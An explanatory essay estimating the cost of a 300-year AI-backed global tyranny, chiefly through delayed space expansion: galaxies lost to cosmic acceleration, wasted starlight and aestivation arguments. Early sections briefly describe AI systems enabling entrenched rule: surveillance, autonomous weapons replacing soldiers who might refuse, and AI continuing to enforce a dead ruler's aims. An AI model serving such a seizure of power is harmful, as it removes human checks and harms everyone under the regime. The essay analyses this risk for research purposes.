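# Delayed cosmic expansion as a cost of a centuries-long AI-backed tyranny

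## What is a long but temporary tyranny, and why would delay be one of its costs?

Totalitarianism is a form of autocracy in which the state enforces the complete subservience of everyone it rules. Researchers who study global risks use the term stable totalitarianism for a totalitarian regime that lasts for a very long time, perhaps forever. They take the idea seriously mainly because artificial intelligence (AI) could do much of what soldiers, informers and heirs have done for rulers so far. A tyranny could also rule all of humanity for several centuries and then fall, which would be far longer than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which lasted decades at most. Many people would suffer and die under it. It would also delay humanity's expansion into space, and during the delay stars would burn down and galaxies would drift out of reach, leaving less for humanity to use.

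Suppose a ruler comes to control AI systems far ahead of anyone else's. Models use data from cameras, phones and payment records to identify would-be organisers before they act. Autonomous weapons make the arrests, so the ruler doesn't need officers or soldiers who might refuse orders. A few rival states give in after a war, and most give in without fighting because they expect to lose. When the ruler dies, the systems go on enforcing the same rules. The regime also forbids anyone to leave the Solar System, since its police couldn't reach a colony around another star. Three hundred years later the regime collapses, and people launch the ships that their ancestors might have launched.

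The reference stall is a period of 300 years without expansion beyond the Solar System, after which expansion goes ahead as it would have done without the delay. This generously assumes that the people who finally set out have the same ships, numbers and intentions that their ancestors would have had, so the only thing wrong with their expansion is that it is late. A treaty that kept everyone at home for 300 years by common consent would produce the same stall without tyranny, and some people would welcome a shorter version. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space among the ways to improve the long-term future.

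### Why earlier regimes fell

No totalitarian regime has lasted anywhere near 300 years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by Stephen Clare for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts Nazi Germany at 12 years, the Soviet Union at 79, and North Korea's Kim dynasty at 76 and counting. The Soviet figure looks a little high, since the revolution of 1917 and the dissolution of 1991 are 74 years apart. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for only four years but murdered about a quarter of the population in that time. The 300-year reference stall is nearly four times as long as the longest of these regimes.

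80,000 Hours traces the collapses to war, resistance and succession. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Popular movements and rival factions can undermine a regime from inside. Rulers also die or step down, and their successors may loosen the system or lose control of it. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. 80,000 Hours also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that foreign defeat and succession are the most likely ways for such a regime to end. If he is right, a regime that governs the whole world no longer faces one of its two main threats, because no foreign army is left to defeat it.

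AI might remove each of these causes. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer or intimidate them until none remained. Surveillance could stop resistance early, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that strikes would lose their force once machines can do the strikers' work. Succession might matter less because an AI system does not age, and copies used to correct errors could keep it pursuing a dead ruler's aims for as long as the hardware lasted.

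None of this makes the outcome likely. New technology could help dissidents as well as rulers, and a would-be world dictator would have to defeat a great many people. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%", though it notes that others have put it as high as 5%. These are estimates of the chance that a regime entrenches itself, not of the chance that one lasts three centuries and then fails.

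### Why "permanent" matters

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable future development. A tyranny that never ended would meet this definition. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) calls that kind of outcome an "unrecoverable dystopia", a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave. Forethought uses the more general term "lock-in" for civilisation entering any state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

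A regime that falls after 300 years may be drastic while it lasts, but it is not permanent. Bostrom sorts risks by how badly they hurt people and by how many generations they hurt. Three centuries of terror would be "crushing" in severity and "trans-generational" in scope, since they would blight about a dozen generations. An existential catastrophe has to affect all future generations, or almost all of them. Similarly, the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, classes a worldwide collapse of civilisation as a global catastrophe, but not an existential one, if civilisation can recover. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a disaster "endurable" if its victims can recover, a category that includes even the Khmer Rouge's atrocities.

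In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) gives a reason to be careful with the distinction between temporary and permanent tyranny, which is that nobody alive at the time can know which kind they live under. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. Judged by expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. If somebody does overthrow the regime, Greaves suggests calling that an "existential eucatastrophe", the opposite of the earlier catastrophe. Judged only by how things turn out, there would then never have been an existential catastrophe. The reference stall uses this second way of judging, because it assumes that the regime falls. Even if the stall turns out to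 do very little harm, that would not reassure people in the regime's tenth year, who could not know it would fall, and it would not be a reason to be relaxed about letting the regime take power.

The other reason is that a loss can be enormous without being permanent. In another of Greaves's cases, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and thinks we might reasonably add a condition of permanence to the definition to exclude it. But the case shows that permanence matters as a sign that a large share of the future's value has been lost. The two usually go together in realistic cases, but for a regime that ends, we have to work out the share directly.

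### Three kinds of cost

A long but temporary tyranny has three effects to count: the harm to people who live under it, the value lost because cosmic expansion starts late, and any lasting changes to what comes afterwards.

The most obvious cost of a long tyranny is the harm to those living under it. According to 80,000 Hours, the worst crimes of twentieth-century regimes killed tens of millions of people, perhaps more than 100 million, and many others lived in constant fear. A world regime would rule billions at a time. If some AI systems turn out to matter morally, harm to them would count too, and a state with no obligations to them could run a great many.

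Lasting changes are harder to specify. The regime's schools, laws and borders may outlive it, and whoever inherits its fleet may decide who settles where. A brief reign can also lead to a long one. A Forethought paper describes a dictator who secures power for 10 years, uses that time to find a way to rule for 20 more, and in those 20 years obtains AI capable enough to make the rule indefinite. In the same paper's simple model, P is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if it does. If catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is P × K.

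In an example from Forethought, a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the unharmed future is worth 100 and there are no other risks, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a small permanent loss of value can outweigh a fair amount of added safety.

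In these terms, the reference stall leaves P unchanged and reduces K to K × (1 − d), where d is the fractional loss, the share of the future's achievable value that disappears because expansion began 300 years late. Lasting changes can affect both P and K, conceivably for the better if people who have just escaped a tyranny take more care over their institutions. The problem is to find d and compare it with the harm and the lasting changes.

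### Why lateness costs anything

Delay destroys value in two ways. The first is that stars are now shining on uninhabited planets, and nobody can collect their energy once it has dispersed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) treats this as an opportunity cost, because an advanced civilisation could have used the energy to support worthwhile lives, and the number of those lives is vast in absolute terms. The second comes from the expansion of the universe.

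Ord (2021) explains the cosmology in *The Edges of Our Universe* with little more than school mathematics. Space is expanding, so distant galaxies recede from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, like marks on a stretching rubber band. The scale factor, a(t), is the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to today, so it equals 1 now and was smaller in the past. The expansion is also speeding up. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy, and the standard model treats it as constant. If that is correct, cosmic distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

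Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together while the space between the clusters grows. Our galaxy belongs to the Local Group, which has 54 other members by Ord's count, and only galaxies in this group will stay within reach.

Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor, which removes the effect of expansion and makes it easier to track what is reachable. Two galaxies in separate groups that are one billion light years apart today will be two billion light years apart when the scale factor reaches 2, but their comoving distance will still be one billion. On a comoving map, the galaxies stay roughly where they are and light slows down, because each comoving light year takes longer to cross as space stretches. Accelerating expansion slows light so much on this map that a signal leaving here today can never travel more than about 16.5 billion comoving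 light years.

The sphere with that radius is the affectable universe, which contains everything that anyone starting from here now could ever reach or influence. A signal sent 300 years from now could reach slightly less of it. Any galaxy between today's limit and that later one will by then be permanently out of reach, since nothing travels faster than light. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to travel from our group of galaxies to the next.

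### Who loses by it

A galaxy that nobody reaches is a loss only if something valuable would have happened there, and people disagree about what counts as valuable. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist, so the settlers who never live because of the delay count as a loss. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating extra people is not in itself an improvement. The delay is then a loss only if some of those people would have gained from an earlier start.

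Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost because the settlement of space starts later than it could have. Other writers have since used the phrase for a much larger loss. The EA Forum wiki entry *Astronomical waste* gives examples, including Carl Shulman's reference to the astronomical waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact". The entry suggests calling that idea "astronomical stakes" and keeping Bostrom's phrase for the loss from delay alone. Only the narrow meaning fits a regime that eventually falls, because the reference stall forfeits the galaxies that move out of reach in 300 years and the energy that stars give off in that time, whereas extinction would forfeit everything humanity could ever have reached.

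## How many galaxies move out of reach during each century of delay?

Roughly 300 to 360 galaxies move out of reach each century, out of about 20 billion that are within reach today. Over the 300 years of the reference stall, about 1,000 galaxies move out of reach, or five and a half in every 100 million. The calculation, nearly all of which comes from Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe*, assumes that dark energy stays constant and that nobody else has settled the galaxies first.

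### How fast the affectable universe shrinks

On the comoving map, light crosses 1/a(t) light years in a year. To find how far a signal can ever get if it leaves at time t, we add up the comoving distance it covers at every later moment:

r(t) = c × ∫ dt′ / a(t′), with the integral running from t to infinity.

Here c is the speed of light and r(t) is the radius of the affectable universe at time t. The sum is finite because a(t) will eventually double every 12 billion years, so each such period adds half as much distance as the one before, just as the terms of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … halve and add up to 2. For a signal that leaves today, the sum is 16.5 billion light years. If space stopped expanding, a(t) would stay fixed and the sum would grow forever.

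No simple formula for a(t) exists, so Ord computes it numerically from the measured densities of matter, radiation and dark energy, which can be done in a spreadsheet. Light emitted at the Big Bang can travel at most 62.9 billion comoving light years. It has travelled 46.4 billion in the 13.8 billion years since then, so anything that leaves now can travel at most 16.5 billion. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the region still within reach has only about 2% of the original volume, and the rest moved out of reach before humans existed.

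Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the remaining radius as a "travel distance budget". A ship in flight spends some of it, and so does a message that has to get home. Waiting spends it too, and the rate is easy to work out. Picture two light signals that leave Earth in the same direction, one today and one a year from now. When the second sets out, the first is one light year ahead. From then on both cross the same stretching space at the same comoving speed, so the second stays one comoving light year behind for ever. The radius therefore shrinks by one light year for each year of waiting. (In general it shrinks by 1/a(t) light years a year, and the scale factor is 1 today by definition.)

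A small fractional change in a sphere's radius changes its volume by three times that fraction. One year of delay therefore costs 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. For the reference stall:

300 × 3 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 0.000000055.

That is about one part in 18 million. Converting this fraction to a number of galaxies requires an estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, which is the least certain input. Ord uses a 2016 estimate by Conselice and colleagues of 0.0009 galaxies per cube of space a million light years on a side. This gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which Ord rounds to 20 billion because the uncertainty is large. The reference stall puts about 950 galaxies out of reach using the lower count, or about 1,090 using the higher one.

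These galaxies sit in a shell only 300 light years thick, far thinner than a typical galaxy is wide. The shell holds so many because it surrounds a sphere 33 billion light years across. The count is an average over time, since galaxies come in groups and clusters, and a whole cluster leaves the affectable universe at roughly the same time. If astronomers have missed many small, faint galaxies, the true count is higher and the average galaxy is smaller and fainter, but the fraction lost each century is the same.

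Independent calculations put the edge in nearly the same place. Olson gets 16.6 billion light years from slightly different cosmological measurements. Astronomers often describe a galaxy's distance by its redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched its light on the way here. Ord's edge is at a redshift of 1.8. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same value and adds that most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past it. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated that a constantly accelerating rocket could get no farther than redshift 1.7. These small differences hardly matter here, because a 1% error in the radius changes the yearly fraction by only 1%.

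The edge of the reachable region lies beyond the distance at which galaxies begin to recede faster than light, which is 14.4 billion light years. About a third of the reachable galaxies are past that distance. A signal can still catch them because expansion also carries the signal away from us, and does so faster as the signal gets further out.

### Delays longer than 300 years

Ord gives rounded percentages for delays of a million years or more. The first row below adds the reference stall, using the calculation above. The middle column shows each percentage as a number of galaxies, out of 20 billion.

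| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | about 1,090 | 0.0000055% |
| 1 million years | about 4 million | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 40 million | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 400 million | 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 4 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 16 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in the Local Group | 99.9999997% |

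The loss grows in proportion to the delay for roughly the first 100 million years. Ord estimates that a delay of about 50 million years would put the first 1% of reachable galaxies out of reach. That delay is nearly 170,000 times as long as the reference stall.

Losing half of the reachable galaxies takes about 4 billion years, not much less than the age of the Earth. The reachable volume halves when its radius falls to 79% of its present value, a loss of 3.4 billion light years. At today's rate, this would take 3.4 billion years. But the radius shrinks more slowly as the scale factor a(t) grows, reaching about 1.3 by then, so the loss takes a little under 4 billion years.

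### The galaxies that ships would reach last

A ship that leaves 300 years late stays 300 comoving light years behind one that leaves on time. It reaches all the same galaxies except those in the outermost shell, which the earlier ship would have reached last. With Ord's cosmological values, light that leaves today needs about 300 billion years to come within 300 light years of the edge of the reachable region. The reference stall therefore removes only galaxies that nobody could have reached until the universe was more than 20 times its present age.

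Ships travelling at or near light speed could reach 50% of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. A 300-year stall would delay these arrivals by more than 300 years, but it wouldn't prevent any of them. The late ship has an extra 300 comoving light years to cover, and each takes a(t) years to cross, where a(t) is the scale factor of the universe, set to 1 today. When ships have reached half of the galaxies, the scale factor will be about 5, so settlers will arrive some 1,500 years late after a journey of nearly 30 billion years.

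The figure of 5.5 parts in 100 million counts every galaxy equally, no matter when settlers reach it. Galaxies reached late might be worth less, because many of today's stars will have burned out by then, and Ord expects a higher proportion of red dwarfs, small dim stars that can last for trillions of years. If a galaxy reached after 100 billion years is worth half as much as an earlier one, the value of the lost galaxies also falls by about half, to under 3 parts in 100 million. If such a galaxy is worth nothing, the delay loses no galaxies of value, and the only remaining loss comes from reaching the other galaxies later.

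Galaxies reached late may also be worth nearly as much as those reached early, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord therefore expects that a patient civilisation could do most of its computing, and support most of its lives, after the groups of galaxies have lost contact with one another. Settlers who arrive after 300 billion years would have missed very little of that period. Even so, the value lost with the unreachable galaxies can exceed 5.5 parts in 100 million only if the last galaxies are worth more than the average, and it is hard to see why they would be.

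The thousand lost galaxies have another odd feature, which is that nobody at home would ever have found out what happened there. Olson works this out from the distance budget. A ship travelling at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance R uses up R/v of the budget, and a signal home uses up another R. Setting R/v + R equal to the whole budget gives the furthest colony that can report back:

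R = v × 16.6 billion light years ÷ (1 + v).

At close to light speed, this boundary is at half the maximum radius, so seven-eighths of the final volume lies beyond it. At 26% of light speed, half the final volume does. Olson points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home galaxy, and wanted distant resources only for use there, would have no reason to settle anything past this boundary. Losing the thousand galaxies would therefore not matter to it.

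It would lose others, however. The boundary for reporting back is a fixed proportion of the budget, so delay shrinks both by the same proportion. With light-speed ships, around 2 billion galaxies lie inside the boundary today, and the reference stall pushes a little over 100 of them outside, which is again 5.5 parts in 100 million. Olson doesn't think value has to stop at the boundary. He compares the far colonies to descendants we will never meet but still care about, and suggests they may be the most important part of what humanity leaves behind.

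### Travel speed

All of this assumes travel at close to the speed of light. Ships that keep up a constant fraction f of light speed get f times as far as light and can reach f³ times the volume. At 10% of light speed, they can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million.

The share lost to delay doesn't depend on the ships' speed, though. Ships that leave before the stall can reach a volume proportional to f³ × r(now)³, and ships that leave after it can reach a volume proportional to f³ × r(300 years from now)³, so f³ cancels in the ratio. At half the speed of light, the stall puts about 140 of 2.5 billion galaxies out of reach, and at a tenth, it puts about one of 20 million out of reach.

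A tiny gain in speed would therefore make up for the stall. A ship travelling at half the speed of light would need to go less than 3 metres per second faster to recover 300 light years out of 16.5 billion. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) makes a similar calculation for arrival times. Over a journey of about a billion light years at close to light speed, a speed increase of around one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. The reference stall excludes such gains by assuming that people leave with the same ships.

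A ship that fires its engines once and then coasts can't keep a constant speed, because cosmic expansion steadily slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far coasting ships could get. Their plan is to take Mercury apart, build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and use the power to launch self-copying probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a rocket only for braking, and its top speed depends on the braking fuel, at 50% of light speed with nuclear fission, 80% with fusion and 99% with antimatter.

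Their counts are much lower than those from Ord's rule, here applied to 20 billion galaxies:

| Speed at launch | Armstrong and Sandberg, probes that coast | Ord's rule, ships that keep their speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 10 billion |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 19 billion |

Coasting explains most of the gap at the lowest speed. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light travels about 4 billion light years if it coasts and 7.7 billion if it constantly restores its speed, so it can reach nearly seven times the volume. Stopping to speed up again once every billion years provides almost all of that gain. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only "bright" galaxies, about half as many per unit of volume as Ord, and used older cosmological measurements that make the affectable universe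 a little smaller.

The number of galaxies within reach depends heavily on engineering, but the fraction lost to delay barely does. With Ord's cosmological values, each year of waiting puts about one in 6 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach for a coasting ship well below light speed, compared with one in 5.5 billion for a ship that keeps its speed.

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the launch itself could take less or more time than the 300-year tyranny, depending on the weight of the self-copying machine. If the machine weighs 30 grams, six hours of the Sun's output is enough to launch all the probes, even in the most demanding case. If it weighs 500 tonnes, which they treat as a reasonable upper bound, launching takes between about 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the rocket.

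### Slow ships and the Local Group

The cancellation works only when galaxies fill the reachable region fairly evenly. Ord takes the universe to look even from a scale of about 300 million light years, and ships need to travel at about 2% of light speed to get that far. At that speed, ships could reach about 160,000 galaxies in an average region, and the reference stall would put less than a hundredth of a galaxy out of reach on average. The stall would almost certainly lose no galaxies, with a very small chance that a group of them would move out of reach during those 300 years. At lower speeds, the number lost depends on which galaxies are nearby.

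Ships launched from Earth's position at less than about 0.2% of light speed can't escape the Milky Way's gravity. A determined civilisation might still get out by moving in stages towards the galaxy's edge, where escape is easier, or by using stray stars between the galaxies as stepping stones. If it never leaves the Milky Way, delay doesn't reduce the number of galaxies it reaches.

The same goes for a civilisation that settles the Local Group and stops there. Gravity binds the group together, so people can set out for Andromeda after 300 years or 300 million and still get there.

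A civilisation might stop at the Local Group out of choice, or because it can't cross the space beyond. Armstrong and Sandberg identify dust as the main obstacle. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy one of their probes, so they plan to send 40 to each galaxy in the hope that one survives. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, they think getting beyond the Local Group would become "problematic". In their formula, the number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so for the most distant galaxies it would jump from about 30 probes each to several hundred trillion.

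Slower probes, however, can survive bigger grains. At 50% or 80% of light speed, the same formula gives fewer than two probes per galaxy, and ten times the dust would raise this to about 1,000 at most. Launching that many of the fusion probes would take about four months of the Sun's output instead of six hours. That much dust seems more likely to slow an expansion than to confine it to the Local Group. If dust did confine the expansion, the reference stall would put no galaxies out of reach, and the only loss from waiting would be the fuel that the stars of those 55 galaxies burn in 300 years.

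## How much usable energy do stars burn away in the meantime?

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. Bostrom pictured suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while other energy disappears unused into black holes. If starlight is the only energy a civilisation can ever use, the reference stall wastes roughly 3 to 6 parts in 100 million of it, about the same as the share of galaxies that move out of reach. If the civilisation can also get energy from the matter stars are made of, the waste falls to about 1 part in a billion.

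### From empty rooms to a rate

A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year it gives off about 1 part in 10 billion of all the light it will ever produce. In 300 years it gives off 3 parts in 100 million. The Sun is nearly halfway through its life, so 300 years of its light is closer to 6 parts in 100 million of what it has left.

Most stars are red dwarfs, which burn far more slowly. One that lasts a trillion years loses only 3 parts in 10 billion of its lifetime light during the stall. The heaviest stars burn out within millions of years, so they lose a much larger share. We can average over all these stars by looking at the output of a whole galaxy.

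Ord puts the Milky Way's output at about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, which comes to 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ joules a year. The natural thing to compare this with is the rest energy of the galaxy's stars, meaning all the energy in their mass according to E = mc². Natale, Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *A radiation transfer model for the Milky Way*, fitted a model of the galaxy's stars and dust to infrared maps of the sky and estimated that the stars weigh as much as 49 billion Suns. Their rest energy is then about 8.8 × 10⁵⁷ joules, and the share radiated each year is:

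1.3 × 10⁴⁵ ÷ 8.8 × 10⁵⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

That is about 1 part in 7 trillion. The galaxy's mass is uncertain because we are inside it and dust hides many of the stars near its centre. *The Milky Way is a less massive galaxy* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at only 26 billion Suns, less than half of an older estimate of 61 billion. The paper found fewer stars in the inner disk than astronomers had inferred by extending the outer disk's pattern inwards. Across this range of masses, the yearly share runs from about 1 part in 8.3 trillion to 1 part in 3.7 trillion.

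Stars can't turn most of their rest energy into light, however. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a Sun-like star radiates only 0.068% of its mass over its whole life, and they treat this as typical. Dividing the yearly share by 0.00068 gives the share of the stars' lifetime light that the galaxy spends in a year:

1.4 × 10⁻¹³ ÷ 0.00068 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

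The loss is about 1 part in 5 billion a year, or 6 parts in 100 million over the reference stall. This is twice the figure for a Sun-like star because the Milky Way is as bright as 100 billion Suns, but its stars have the mass of only about 50 billion Suns. Heavy stars produce far more than their share of the light. If the galaxy is as light as Lian and colleagues propose, the loss over 300 years would be 12 parts in 100 million.

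For most galaxies these figures are probably too high. Ships would take about 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies, and by then all the Sun-like stars that exist today will have burned out. The stall makes ships arriving then about 1,500 years late, but a red dwarf with a trillion years left loses only 1.5 parts in a billion of its remaining light during that delay. The proportion wasted is greatest in the galaxies that settlers reach first.

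### What counts as fuel

Light carries away less than 0.1% of a star's mass. Nearly all the rest remains in the dead star and the gas it shed before burning out. How much the lost starlight matters depends on whether anyone can get energy from this remaining mass.

Black holes offer one way to do it. Matter falling towards a black hole usually spirals inwards through a disk, where friction makes it hot enough to shine before it crosses the edge. Ord notes that this converts 5.7% of the matter's rest mass into light, more than 80 times what a Sun-like star manages by fusion. Settlers could collect a star's light for as long as it lasted and then feed the dead star and the gas it had shed to a black hole. They would get nearly 5.8% of the star's rest energy in all, and a year of wasted starlight would cost them:

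1.4 × 10⁻¹³ ÷ 0.058 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹².

Depending on the mass estimate, the annual loss is 2 to 5 parts in a trillion, or 0.6 to 1.4 parts in a billion over 300 years. Settlers who ignored starlight and used only black holes would lose even less, since if they arrived late they would find the same stars with very slightly less mass. They could also use dead stars. Lian and colleagues estimate that white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes make up nearly a quarter of the Milky Way's stellar mass.

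Settlers who can already cross billions of light years, and who have trillions of years to work on the problem, would probably find a better way to get energy from stars than solar panels. They might move stars to a black hole and build a power station around it, though nobody knows how to build one and moving the stars would be an enormous project.

The other half of Bostrom's image is unused energy lost to black holes. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the mass going into new stars ends up inside black holes. Natale and colleagues find that the Milky Way turns about 1.25 Suns' worth of gas into stars each year, so black holes take in about 0.03 Suns' worth a year. That is more than four times the mass that the galaxy loses as light, but over the reference stall it adds up to 9 Suns out of 49 billion, or about 2 parts in 10 billion. Some of that energy may be recoverable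 too, because physicists have worked out ways to extract energy from black holes in principle.

Gas loss to galactic winds is harder to estimate. Exploding stars and active galactic centres blow gas outwards, at a rate that Sandberg and colleagues put at 0.01 to 10 times the rate at which stars form. In large galaxies, less than 4% of this gas may escape the gravity of the unseen dark matter around them. At the top of both ranges, the Milky Way would lose half a Sun's mass a year, or 3 billionths of its stellar mass over 300 years. Gas falling in from outside could more than replace this loss.

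### Gas and stars still to come

The fuel supply counted so far includes only existing stars. According to Ord, new ones will keep forming for between 1 and 100 trillion years. At the Milky Way's present rate, the stars that form in a year will eventually give off about an eighth as much light as the whole galaxy radiates in that year, so they offset only a small part of the loss.

The hydrogen in those new stars already existed as gas. If we count that gas as fuel from the start, the total supply is larger and the fraction wasted is smaller. The Milky Way has about 4.8 billion Suns' worth of gas, a tenth of its stellar mass, which lowers the fraction wasted by about a tenth. This gas would last less than 4 billion years at the present rate of star formation, but dying stars return some of their material and more gas falls in. Across the reachable universe, Sandberg and colleagues estimate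 that the gas within galaxies has nearly a third of the mass of the stars, so the average correction is a bit larger.

There is far more gas between the galaxies. Fukugita and Peebles estimate in *The Cosmic Energy Inventory* that about nine-tenths of all ordinary matter is warm, thin plasma outside stars and dense clusters. They inferred this amount mainly from what was left after counting other ordinary matter, so it is less certain than their figures for stars. Sandberg and colleagues' table gives about 17 times as much mass in intergalactic gas as in stars, and about 100 times as much in dark matter. Ord doubts that anyone could gather such thin gas, and we know of almost no way to use dark matter. If settlers could use either, 300 years of wasted starlight would be an even smaller share of their resources.

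### Adding the galaxies

The reference stall also puts 55 parts per billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The table shows the sum of this loss and the wasted starlight, in parts per billion. Figures that depend on the Milky Way's mass use the estimate of 49 billion Suns.

| What the civilisation can use | Starlight wasted in 300 years | Galaxies lost in 300 years | Total for 300 years | Total for one year |
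|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light from Sun-like stars | 30 | 55 | 85 | 0.28 |
| Light from the Milky Way's mix of stars | 64 | 55 | about 120 | 0.39 |
| Starlight, then black holes | 0.75 | 55 | 55 | 0.18 |
| All the rest energy of stars | 0.04 | 55 | 55 | 0.18 |

The total is therefore at most about 1 part in 10 million. Using the lighter Milky Way would raise the second row to about 175 parts per billion, or 1 part in 6 million. But that row applies the Milky Way's present rate of burning to every galaxy, including those that settlers won't reach until their stars are mostly red dwarfs, so I would still treat 1 part in 10 million as a fair upper limit rather than a best guess.

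Once a civilisation can use more than starlight, most of the loss from delay comes from galaxies moving out of reach, because each one takes everything with it, including its dead stars, gas and black holes. A galaxy that settlers reach late has lost only some light. Ord likewise says that if settlers could harness any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the light lost before they set up solar collectors would be "insignificant".

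A civilisation that never leaves the Local Group loses only the fuel that stars burn during the delay. This is about 6 parts in 100 million of its usable energy if it relies on starlight, and less than 1 part in a billion if it can also use black holes.

### Could waiting pay?

All of this assumes that a joule is worth the same whenever somebody spends it. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it may be worth vastly more in the far future. They start from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires an energy of at least

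E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Computers can avoid most erasures by running in a way that they could reverse, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, works out that a joule pays for thirty times as many erasures at 10 degrees above absolute zero as at room temperature.

Empty space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This temperature falls as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by faint radiation associated with the accelerating expansion. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) uses the temperature of the cosmic horizon and finds that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit also levels off, after falling with the expansion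 rate.

Once the universe cools to its minimum temperature, a joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore gather resources, lie dormant while the universe cooled, and then use them. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens.

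The full gain is probably unachievable. Near the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to start at a hundred-millionth of a degree, in about 270 billion years. At that temperature, a joule could still erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can today. Below it, errors come mostly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce.

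Aestivation delays the use of resources, not their collection, so a tyranny does its descendants no favour by making them wait to expand. The dormant civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues describe expands first, then saves its energy until the universe is colder and each joule supports more computation. During the 300-year reference stall, the background cools by about 2 parts in 100 million, and settlers who wanted that gain could arrive on time and leave their energy unused for 300 years. If they arrive late, they wait just as long but reach fewer galaxies. The computation that the galaxies they miss could have supported is lost too, so the fraction lost stays the same even if each joule eventually supports 10³⁰ times as much.

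Aestivation weakens the case for worrying about starlight, because civilisations that sleep for a trillion years will miss most of the light from today's stars anyway. Sandberg and colleagues don't think such civilisations would bother to put the stars out, since fusion uses up so little of a star's mass.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the main reason for waiting. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. An engine running on the heat that flows from a hot object to a cold one can power the erasing, and the disorder removed from the computer's memory goes into the cold object. This can continue until both objects are at the same temperature, without using the background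 radiation. The universe is full of such temperature differences, so a civilisation can compute now without giving up any later gain.

In Sandberg and colleagues' argument, all the disorder has to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting helps in that case, but they think it arises only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference in it that could yield energy. After that, the civilisation can exploit only the temperature difference between its own warm matter and the cooling sky. The gain grows with the square of the temperature drop, so using each small drop as it comes yields almost nothing compared with waiting for one large drop.

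They also suggest that a civilisation could put off that stage by enclosing some background radiation in an insulated box and using it as another cold object. It could repeat this for as long as it found matter to build boxes, so even inert matter would be worth collecting. They admit that their model leaves out features of the real expanding universe that might undermine both sides' arguments.

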